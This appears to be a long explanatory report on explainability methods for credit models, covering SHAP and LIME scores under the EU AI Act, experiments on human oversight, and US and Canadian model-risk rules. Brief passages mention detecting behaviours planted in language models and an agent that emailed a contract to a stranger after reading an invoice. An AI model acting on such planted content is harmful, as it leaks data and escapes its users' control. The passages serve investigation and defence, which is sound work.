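- Combined: (0.88 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.84

SHAP scores highest under every article. It scores 0.80 for Article 86, followed by Anchors at 0.68; 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, followed by RuleSHAP at 0.70; and 0.76 for Article 11 and Annex IV, followed by RuleSHAP at 0.73. LIME scores only 0.30 under Articles 13 and 14.

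Before scoring, Sovrano and colleagues removed any method that did not fit an article's scope or timing. Annex IV requires a global explanation before release, so they excluded LIME, Anchors, CEM and DiCE, which each explain a single output after the model has produced it. They excluded PDP for Article 86 because a curve averaged over all applicants cannot explain why one applicant was refused.

This filter is sensible for DiCE but rather strict for LIME. SHAP passes because developers can combine its shares over many cases into a picture of the whole model. But Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to get such a picture from LIME too, by selecting a representative set of explained cases. A provider could run either method on test data before release.

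### How much the scores can bear

The three researchers asked ChatGPT for initial marks, then checked them against the literature and changed every one before publication. The published marks are therefore the researchers' own judgements, although ChatGPT's estimates may still have influenced them. The researchers resolved disagreements by rereading the relevant papers. They did not run the ten methods on a common set of models.

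The scale is ordinal, so a 4 is better than a 3 by an unknown amount, but averaging treats every step as equal. Because the lowest mark is 1, dividing by 5 also gives a method 0.2 for a property it lacks entirely. If a 1 counted as zero and a 5 as one, SHAP's 0.84 would become 0.80 and LIME's 0.30 would fall to about 0.13. The ranking would stay the same, but the change shows that SHAP's original score does not mean "84 per cent compliant". Sovrano and colleagues write that the scores do not prove legal compliance and are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the study.

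Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the ranking, but the marks are at least as uncertain as the weights. Under Article 86, SHAP scores 0.80 and DiCE, a counterfactual method, scores 0.67. SHAP's lead depends entirely on stability, where it gets a 4 and DiCE gets a 1. If both had the same stability mark, their overall scores would be identical, because DiCE gains as much for using fewer factors as it loses on faithfulness.

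DiCE, CEM and RuleSHAP tie for third place under Article 86, at exactly two thirds, but the study's table of the top three lists only RuleSHAP, which is the first author's method.

The legal half of the study is also an interpretation, because the Act does not mention stability or sparsity. It is reasonable to infer that an explanation that changes on every run is not "meaningful" under Article 86, but no court has yet ruled so.

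### Is SHAP stable?

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same applicant. In one example, a neural network refused a loan with high confidence. The first run listed loan size, existing credit lines and loan length as the top reasons. The second listed three different ones: savings, current account status and credit history.

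This example is more extreme than the average result. The test compared five runs, each using 100 reference cases, the number common in SHAP's own tutorials. With the same kind of network, the top factor stayed the same in about 96 per cent of runs on two small datasets, one of them on credit. On a larger credit dataset, the top factor differed in 43 per cent of the comparisons between pairs of runs. The shares had barely changed, but several factors had similar shares, so small shifts reordered them. For a bank that sends applicants a list of top reasons, keeping the order stable matters more than keeping the exact shares stable.

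Using clusters of similar applicants as the reference made the results much more repeatable, but the top three factors often differed from those from SHAP with the full training data. A bank could therefore get repeatable results that are no closer to those from the full data.

Sovrano and colleagues could partly defend SHAP's stability mark of 4, because their marks for faithfulness assume exact Shapley values and they warn that approximations can do worse. Fast exact algorithms exist for decision trees, and a bank that used one with a fixed set of reference applicants would get the same shares every time. The mark is fair in that case but too generous for a neural network with 100 random reference cases. Lowering it to 1, the mark LIME and DiCE received, would reduce SHAP's score under Articles 13 and 14 from 0.84 to 0.69, just below that of RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP itself and might also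 deserve a lower mark.

The score of 1 for DiCE may be too harsh. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that importance scores calculated from DiCE's counterfactuals hardly changed when its diversity setting was changed, with correlations above 0.96 on four datasets. Individual counterfactuals could still vary between runs, so this is stronger evidence that the importance scores are stable than that the explanation an applicant receives is stable.

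### Disagreement between methods

Different methods disagree even more. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues that tested six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on credit-risk data. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important factors overall but ordered them differently. LIME's top factor, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

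Agreement between attribution methods is not conclusive either, because methods that share an assumption can all be wrong. *XALIGN* (2026) describes a German credit dataset on which three attribution methods agreed about some facts, but rules extracted from the model indicated the opposite.

The way a bank stores its data can also affect the explanation of a prediction. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports experiments that replaced exact ages with age bands and kept the model fixed. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people. But for 45 to 94 per cent, depending on the setup, the share SHAP attributed to age changed substantially while the prediction stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP, which supports the study's ranking of the two.

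*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions of the Shapley value on five datasets, including credit and fraud data. It used two common tests of faithfulness. One removes the most important inputs first and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls, and the other puts them back and measures how quickly it rises. A different definition scored best on each test, and the one that scored best on the second was also the most sensitive to small changes in the input. A single score of 5 for SHAP's faithfulness therefore covers methods that behave quite differently.

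*RelShap* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It argues that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect when the alternatives resemble the data the model learned from, and that large distortions come from skewed or manipulated references. This is compatible with the example of applicants A and B, who were deliberately very different. Its argument suggests that a bank can avoid much of the problem by using a large, representative reference group, but also that a bank wishing to hide a factor could choose a skewed one. That second possibility is hard to reconcile with SHAP's score of 4 for resisting manipulation.

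Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually impossible to say which method is correct until someone specifies the assumptions. They cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind a result. This kind of reporting seems right for Annex IV too. A regulator has something to test if a provider documents its reference group, its treatment of absent inputs and the results of repeated runs, but not if the provider states only that it uses SHAP.

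### Models that need no separate explanation

Sovrano and colleagues left out readable models that make the decisions themselves, so their ranking covers only ways of explaining a black box. Even Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, wrote that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

A logistic regression explained by its weights would arguably rate a 5 for all three kinds of faithfulness and for stability. Even if it rated only a 4 for resisting manipulation, as SHAP does, the study's formula would give it a score of 0.95 under Articles 13 and 14. This figure is no more rigorous than the others, but it shows how much the comparison leaves out.

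A readable model still doesn't settle which reason comes first. For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley share is simply

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

In application 5517, measured from zero, debts of 45 per cent of income took 1.80 off the total and one missed payment took off 0.70. If the average applicant has debts of 30 per cent and 0.1 missed payments, then measured from that average, debt took off 15 × 0.04 = 0.60 and the missed payment took off 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63. The missed payment now has the larger effect, so the choice of reference matters here too. But an auditor can see both weights and redo the sum with any reference in a minute, without wondering whether a sampling error produced the answer.

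Where a bank has shown that its black box is clearly more accurate than an interpretable model, post hoc methods are better than no explanation, because a less accurate model would refuse more people who would have repaid. For credit decisions with a few dozen inputs, though, the results above support Rudin's view that the bank should have to show this advantage before using a black box. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested logistic regression as one of two industry-standard models for fast risk decisions.

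### What carries over to language models

The readable-model approach does not work for large language models, because nobody can follow their billions of parameters. The other methods still apply to some extent, because they need only inputs and outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to work on text by removing words, and Sovrano has tested whether RuleSHAP can reveal behaviours planted in language models.

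Both attribution methods need a single number to explain, such as the probability that a model answers "refuse", and a long reply has no obvious equivalent. If every word of a long prompt is a separate input, there are also too many groups of words to test them all, and deleting words at random produces sentences that no user would write.

Larger units make the calculation feasible. For the agent that emailed a contract to a stranger, investigators could divide what it had read into the user's request, the invoice, earlier messages and the address book, which gives only 16 combinations. They would run each combination several times, because agents do not always behave the same way, and count how often the contract was sent. They would then use the Shapley formula to calculate the invoice's share of the responsibility. If that share was large, they could do a counterfactual search by hand,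 removing the invoice's sentences one at a time.

A lender can also limit what the language model does. If the model only extracts income and debts from an applicant's documents and a logistic regression calculates the score, the lender can explain the score exactly. It still has to check that the model read the documents correctly.

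## Experiments on whether explanations help people check AI decisions

Even a faithful explanation helps with oversight only if the person who reads it makes better decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act is based on the expectation that overseers who can interpret an output will notice when something is wrong. TechDispatch (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists as an assumption the idea that explainable AI improves oversight.

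Experiments can test whether explanations help people check AI decisions, as long as they measure three outcomes separately: whether people understood the explanation, whether they trusted or followed the system more, and whether they caught its mistakes. A loan officer may understand exactly why the model refused an application, feel reassured, and miss that the refusal was wrong.

### Over-reliance

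People over-rely on a system when they accept its advice even though it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject advice that is right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes good reliance as calibrated, meaning that people's trust matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand.

Suppose a model decides 100 loan applications, getting 80 right and wrongly refusing the other 20. An officer who sees only the decisions accepts 72 of the right ones and overrides 10 of the wrong ones, so 82 applicants get the right result. The bank then adds persuasive explanations, and the officer accepts 76 of the right decisions but overrides only 6 of the wrong ones. The total is still 82, but 14 of the model's wrongful refusals now stand instead of 10. Overall accuracy doesn't show this change, so an experiment has to report results separately for the model's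 right and wrong decisions.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* summarises a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues that found something similar. Explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The human and the AI together were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

### Four explanations of a credit decision

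The largest recent trial comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they had applied for credit. Everyone saw the same five applications and accepted or challenged the algorithm's decision on each. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers.

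The algorithm was a simple decision tree that predicted missed payments. Two of its decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals. One refusal was based on a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. Another was based only on debt collection accounts and did not take into account an income of £180,000. The third did not take into account an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four explanations:

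- **Data list:** all the data available to the algorithm, including data it did not consider, with their sources and the averages for past applicants
- **Factor list:** only the factors the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction
- **Combined:** the factors, importance and direction, plus sources and averages
- **Combined with rule:** the same, plus the exact decision rule

The table shows results for the data list and, for the other versions, the difference in percentage points.

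| Outcome | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined with rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Understanding:* knew which factor mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| *Understanding:* knew the algorithm's role | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| *Attitude:* found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| *Attitude:* felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
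| *Judgement:* accepted the correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Judgement:* caught the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| *Judgement:* caught the reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| *Judgement:* caught the failure to consider income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were better at naming its most important factor and more confident that they could challenge it, but they caught fewer of its errors. On average, those with only the data list caught 2.2 of the three wrongful refusals, and those who also saw the decision rule caught 1.8. Nearly everyone with only the data list still accepted the correct refusal, so the list did not just make them suspicious of every decision.

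Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether it had followed that logic and stopped asking whether the logic was good, but the trial was not designed to test this. Another, simpler reason may be that the data list was the only explanation that included facts the algorithm had not considered. A list of the factors behind a decision can be faithful and still not show that the model ignored a large income.

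The trial had no group without an explanation, so it compares formats but can't show whether any of them is better than no explanation. The "right" answer was also debatable in the last two cases. A lender may reasonably refuse someone with a recent debt collection account, whatever they earn, and a participant who had read the rule may have taken "correct" to mean that the algorithm had applied it properly. That could account for part of the 18-point fall, but it is a less likely reason for the falls among people who never saw the rule.

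### Professionals who knew the AI was biased

The participants in the FCA trial played applicants. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested people closer to the overseers described in Article 14. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023.

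The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done two tasks: adding up numbers for five minutes, and deciding how much to pay back after receiving a loan that tripled in value. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money based on how one of the chosen applicants had performed.

| Group | Participants | What they saw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 460 | Each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score |
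| Fair AI | 474 | The same, plus grades from a model that ignored gender and nationality |
| Generic AI | 477 | The same, plus grades from a model that favoured men and Germans |

Both AI groups saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade, produced with LIME, for every characteristic. The researchers also told the professionals in the generic group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

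The professionals followed both models about equally, and not very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. But the grades still influenced them. They favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

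This result is discouraging for oversight because the professionals already knew about the flaw and could see the grade for gender on the screen, yet still shifted in the direction the model favoured. They also relied too little on the fair model, partly by overriding it in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred.

The payments may have made this worse, because most participants would have earned more by always following either model. Real banks create similar pressures, though. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Because every AI group saw the grades for each characteristic, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse without the grades.

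### The effect of the answer itself

Some of the harm comes from showing people an AI's answer, with or without an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, who gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions. The same work cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI.

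*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a newer test that included 122 low-confidence questions, the kind where human judgement is most needed. The AI had got 76 of them wrong. Help based on the AI's top two answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions it had got right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the other 76. When people saw the AI's answers directly, they adopted wrong ones more often than not. This did not happen when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer.

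An explanation can add to this effect by making a wrong answer more convincing. Martens and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which people believe they understand a model's logic when it is too complex for them. An explanation that fits what a person already thinks is especially risky because it gives them no reason to check further. A loan officer who reads "high debts, one missed payment" will see nothing unusual in the refusal of application 5517, even if the missed payment is a clerical error.

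### Better formats, better-prepared readers

Supporters of explanation can reply that other designs work better than the ones these experiments tested. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cites several. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first, and can reduce over-reliance. One version gives people only part of the explanation. Contrastive explanations that address a person's likely misconceptions can improve their own decision-making skills.

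The effect of explanations also depends on who receives them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) cites a study in which doctors who were not specialists in the task benefited from correct advice with explanations when they reviewed X-rays. But this does not show that the same doctors would reject wrong advice.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers are usually either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures, and argues that the design of their job deserves more attention. Experience alone does not seem to be enough. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether the resulting decisions had been right, even though 55 per cent of them often used decision-support systems at work.

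These are good reasons to keep improving explanations, but a bank can't rely on a method's success in someone else's experiment, because even within a single trial, the FCA's four versions gave different results for different errors.

### Explanations for contesting a decision

A stronger reply is that explanations have purposes besides catching errors. Martens and colleagues list five purposes, including justifying individual decisions to the people affected and helping developers improve a model. The GDPR right to an explanation would help applicants contest decisions even if loan officers learned nothing from the explanations.

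The FCA trial supports this for factual errors. More than 90 per cent of people in every group challenged the refusal that relied on a non-existent debt collection account. They could do so only because the explanation showed the data the algorithm had used. Real applicants may do less well because they have to remember or look up their history, while participants had a correct profile in front of them.

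The same trial gives less reason to think that explanations help applicants challenge a model's logic. At best, about half of participants noticed that the algorithm had failed to consider a very high income, and they were less likely to notice when given the list of factors that many lenders would send. An applicant may need to know which facts the bank held but did not use.

### Supervisors and the human in the loop

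*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three kinds of human oversight. A human *in* the loop approves each decision, a human *on* the loop monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Financial supervisors have begun to doubt that human-in-the-loop oversight can work for AI agents.

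According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, was still asking in 2024 where, and to what degree, a human should be in the loop. In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes, and added that the Bank's frameworks were not built with autonomous agents in mind. Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were sufficient.

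A month earlier, in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported similar views from executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

At three roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026), several participants from banks and insurers wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the results of whole systems. According to the law firm TLT's summary, the FCA's Mills Review of July 2026 predicts that people will gradually move from doing tasks to setting limits and overseeing outcomes.

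Breeden was talking about agents that trade and make payments too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to approve every step. In the experiments, people had plenty of time and only a handful of decisions to check, and they still missed errors. Neither her concern nor the experiments justify removing people from lending decisions altogether. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes from a study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

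### Requiring explanations without testing them

All four of the FCA's explanations would satisfy a rule that only required lenders to explain their decisions. A regulator might prefer the one with the decision rule, because it was the most complete and its readers were the most likely to find the information sufficient. But those readers also let the largest number of wrongful refusals stand. A bank that chose its explanations by asking customers which they liked could easily make the same mistake as that regulator.

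A duty to explain is therefore easier to defend as a way to let people contest decisions than as a safeguard against errors. If lawmakers want it to be a safeguard, they need to require evidence that it works as one. While the AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argued for mandatory tests of human oversight. The draft European standard on human oversight covers testing for automation bias. In the UK, the FCA's Consumer Duty already requires firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes for customers, although it has no specific rule on explaining AI.

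A bank could run such a test by mixing known errors into a set of past applications. Some officers would see only the model's decision, others the decision with an explanation, and others no AI output. The bank would then count how many wrong decisions each group overrode and how many right ones it left alone. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides in normal use as well, though a high override rate may mean either that officers are catching errors or that they are imposing their own prejudices.

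The main objection to compulsory testing is its cost. At the usual statistical settings (a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect), a bank would need about 100 independent judgements per group to detect a fall in error-catching from 77 to 59 per cent. Detecting a fall from 77 to 71 per cent would take about 830 per group, and more if the same few officers made them all. Few small lenders could collect that many. A regulator could run the larger trials and publish the explanation formats that performed well, leaving each lender to check for large failures with its own staff and customers.

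## Bank rules on model risk

Banks have their own testing routine, called model risk management, which is more than a decade older than NIST's framework and the AI Act. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The people who manage it ask whether a model is sound and whether it still performs. Security teams and refused applicants would not normally ask either question.

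Suppose that 60 in 100 applicants with scores of about 0.38 would repay. Their scores are far too low, and the bank is turning away customers it would have profited from. The security log shows no problem, because nobody has attacked the loan model. The letter about application 5517 is still accurate, because high debts and a missed payment did lower the score.

### The US guidance of April 2026

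The current US text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped the field since 2011, but kept its main elements. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

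The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Logistic regression and neural networks both qualify, but a fixed rule such as "refuse anyone who has been bankrupt in the past year" does not if it isn't based on such theory.

How closely a bank should examine a model depends on the model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions and problems in the input data. Materiality combines the model's purpose with how much business depends on it. A simple model that prices every mortgage needs much closer examination than a complicated one that forecasts queues at branches. A sound model can also be risky if a bank uses it for something it was not built for, such as using a car loan model to score small businesses.

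The guidance relies on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need enough expertise to find a flaw, enough independence to report it, and enough standing to make others act on it. A validator lacks independence if their bonus depends on the launch date, and lacks standing if nobody has to answer their reports.

### Checking the design

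Validation has three parts, and the first is conceptual soundness. Validators assess the model's design, including its assumptions, its data and the judgements behind them, and the tests its developers ran.

For a logistic regression, much of this can be done by reading the weights. More debt should lower the estimated chance of repayment, so a positive weight on debt would need a strong justification. A gradient-boosted model is harder to check because it adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Economic theory doesn't predict what any individual tree should look like.

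The agencies recognise this problem. They accept that validators will sometimes need to examine the theory behind a model, but suggest that where this is impractical, "interpretability measures" and benchmarking, which means comparing the model with others, may work better. Interpretability appears nowhere else in the guidance, and the word "explainability" does not appear. The agencies do not define interpretability measures or name any.

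Such a measure can expose a misleading pattern that a model has learned. Suppose the bank used to approve applicants with three missed payments only if a relative guaranteed the loan. Those borrowers nearly always repaid, but the training data has no column for guarantors. The boosted model therefore learns to rate applicants with three missed payments as safer than those with one. A plot of the average score against the number of missed payments would show the curve turning upwards, which an experienced lender would question.

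Benchmarking might not reveal the flaw. If the validators compared the boosted model with a logistic regression on past loans, the boosted model could well perform better, partly because it had learned this false pattern. They would notice the problem only if they examined where the two models disagreed. Because the agencies offer the two techniques as alternatives, a bank could choose benchmarking alone and validate a black-box model without explaining any of it.

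### Comparing predictions with results

Outcomes analysis, the second part of validation, compares a model's output with what later happened. Suppose the bank approved 1,000 borrowers whom the model gave a 95 per cent chance of repaying. It should expect about 50 defaults. If the borrowers default independently of each other, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9

The 66 defaults are 2.3 standard deviations above the expected 50, which would happen by chance only about once in 100 times. The validators should investigate, although the model may not be wrong. Defaults are often not independent, and the closure of one large factory could account for all 16 extra defaults.

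This method cannot test whether the bank was right to refuse an applicant, because the bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. It could refuse good applicants for years while its results for approved borrowers looked excellent. Lending to a small random sample of people just below the cut-off would provide the missing evidence, but it would also lead to some extra defaults.

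### Watching for decline

The third part, ongoing monitoring, checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. Loans can take a year or more to go bad, so banks also look for earlier signs. A common one is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band now with the share when the bank built the model:

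PSI = Σ (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

| Score band | Share then | Share now | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.130 |

A common rule of thumb is that a bank should investigate an index value above 0.1 and treat one above 0.25 as a major shift. The agencies do not prescribe the index or these limits, and they let each bank set its own performance thresholds. If a model breaches those thresholds, the bank may recalibrate it, rebuild it or apply an overlay (a manual adjustment to its output).

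A security team could use much of the same data, but it would also need other evidence, because an intruder who copied the whole model would not change the index or the default rate.

### A standard that examiners cannot enforce

Supervisory guidance in the US does not have the force of law. In the new text, the agencies go further and state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

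According to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026), the OCC and the FDIC adopted in August a new, uniform definition of the second ground, "unsafe or unsound practice", as part of an effort to focus examiners on material financial risks and compliance with the law. As a result, examiners will probably find it easier to challenge a model that is losing the bank money than a profitable one that nobody there understands. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, concerned about oversight of AI-enabled risks, urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

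The agencies also withdrew older documents that dealt with explainability more directly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded a booklet of the same name from the Comptroller's Handbook. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the booklet's 2021 edition called for a decision on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use, and instructed examiners to check whether banks' risk ratings took explainability into account. The new guidance contains neither point.

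### Generative AI and the missing request for information

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's general risk management should still determine what controls these systems need. In April 2026, the agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. By late November, there was no public sign of the request.

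Bank examiners have begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite.

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers the rest. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it to act, and how closely people oversee it. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal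 documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a use of super intelligence. Under the framework, some model risk principles "may be instructive" for these systems, and monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance. The framework sets no enforceable standards. It gives banks a good idea of what an examiner may ask but doesn't specify which answers would be sufficient.

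### Explainability as an unstated requirement

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk rules from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US in September 2025. They found that few mentioned explainability but many implicitly required it. Directors cannot challenge a model they do not understand, developers cannot document logic they cannot describe, and validators cannot judge whether an opaque design is sound. The 2011 US guidance called for business staff to question a model's assumptions when its output made no sense, which is also difficult when the assumptions are unknown.

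Risk ratings make the explanation requirements strictest for the models that are hardest to explain. A complex model in an important role gets a high rating, which brings more demanding checks. The Swiss banking-law centre CDBF says that, applied strictly, the rules effectively prohibit the most advanced models.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose several changes:

- **Standards by use:** banks would set an acceptable level of explainability for each use, with higher levels where errors are costly or outsiders need reasons.
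- **Several methods at once:** one technique may not be informative enough for a complex model, or suit every audience.
- **Justified complexity:** developers would have to show how much better a complex model performs than a simpler one, under widely varying conditions.
- **Limited waivers:** a bank could use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better".

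For example, suppose a logistic regression and a boosted model each pick the safest 8,000 of 10,000 past borrowers. Of the regression's picks, 400 defaulted, compared with 340 of the boosted model's. At a loss of $5,000 per default, the boosted model would have saved $300,000. The bank can weigh that saving against the drawbacks of a model it understands less well, but it should first check that the advantage holds in data from a recession. The paper also cites Canadian work suggesting that complex models do not always predict better, so the bank may find no advantage.

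A waiver would come with safeguards, including frequent tests of whether results are stable and repeatable, continuous monitoring of outputs, stronger data governance, human oversight, and circuit breakers that stop a model automatically in extreme conditions. For models that calculate regulatory capital, the minimum funds a bank must hold against losses, the paper suggests a stricter output floor. With a floor of 80 per cent, a bank that needs $100 million under the standard formula would have to hold at least $80 million, even if its own model calculated $60 million.

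The capital floor is a good safeguard because it limits the damage even when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. The safeguards for other uses are less convincing substitutes for explanation. The false pattern about missed payments would be stable and repeatable, and it would not trigger a circuit breaker until the bank had lent to many such applicants without guarantors. Human oversight is also weak, because people in the experiments often missed errors. Even with a waiver from a bank supervisor, a lender would still have a separate legal duty to give refused applicants accurate reasons.

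### Canada's Guideline E-23

Three days after that paper came out, Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published *Guideline E-23* (2025), which explicitly mentions explainability. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had seen only the 2023 draft. In its response to comments on the guideline, OSFI reports that institutions asked for more guidance on explainability and that it added some throughout the model's life cycle.

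Explainability comes up at five stages:

1. **Rationale:** the model's owner considers how much explainability an advanced technique needs, and whether a black box calls for other controls.
2. **Data:** accurate, representative and traceable data should make the model and its outputs easier to explain.
3. **Development:** the institution sets explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, autonomy, legal context and effect on customers.
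4. **Review:** independent reviewers may evaluate whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use.
5. **Deployment:** staff check the requirements again and pass explanations to the people who need them.

OSFI's section on monitoring covers drift, changes in data and breaches of thresholds, but not whether explanations remain accurate. This omission is odd because a model that retrains itself could start refusing people for new reasons while its accuracy stayed the same. Cybersecurity appears mainly as a risk to assess before deployment, with a reference to separate OSFI guidelines.

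The Canadian guideline is more explicit than the American one, but it does not set a minimum level of explainability or name a method. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the guideline prohibits no modelling approach. An institution may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating controls, or if the people responsible for the model justify using it. The waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose is stricter, since it would require clearly better performance, a limited gap in explainability, and safeguards.

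### A credit model and an assistant in the same bank

Suppose a national bank with $80 billion in assets and a Canadian subsidiary uses two systems on both sides of the border. One is a gradient-boosted credit model that the bank built. The other is an outside supplier's language-model assistant, which answers staff questions about lending policy and summarises applicants' documents.

| | Credit model | Language-model assistant |
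| --- | --- | --- |
| US guidance (Federal Reserve) | Covered: design review, outcomes analysis and monitoring | Excluded, but the bank should still choose suitable controls |
| Examiner framework (OCC) | Less relevant, because the US guidance applies | Main subject: permitted uses, risk classification, oversight and testing |
| Guideline E-23 (OSFI), from May 2027 | Covered, with explainability requirements that reflect its effect on customers | Covered, though the bank may exempt it from most requirements if its risk is negligible |
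| Proposals of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | A high standard of explainability, or a waiver with safeguards | A lower standard for internal use, rising if it affects customers |

US guidance is more detailed for the boosted model, which is easier to explain than the assistant. Validators can run the boosted model on any applicant, plot its response to each input and calculate exact Shapley values for its trees. They can't do any of this in the same way for the assistant, which may give different answers to the same question. OSFI's definition of a model covers both systems, because it includes AI methods that process data to generate results, and OSFI adopts a definition of AI that includes systems that generate content.

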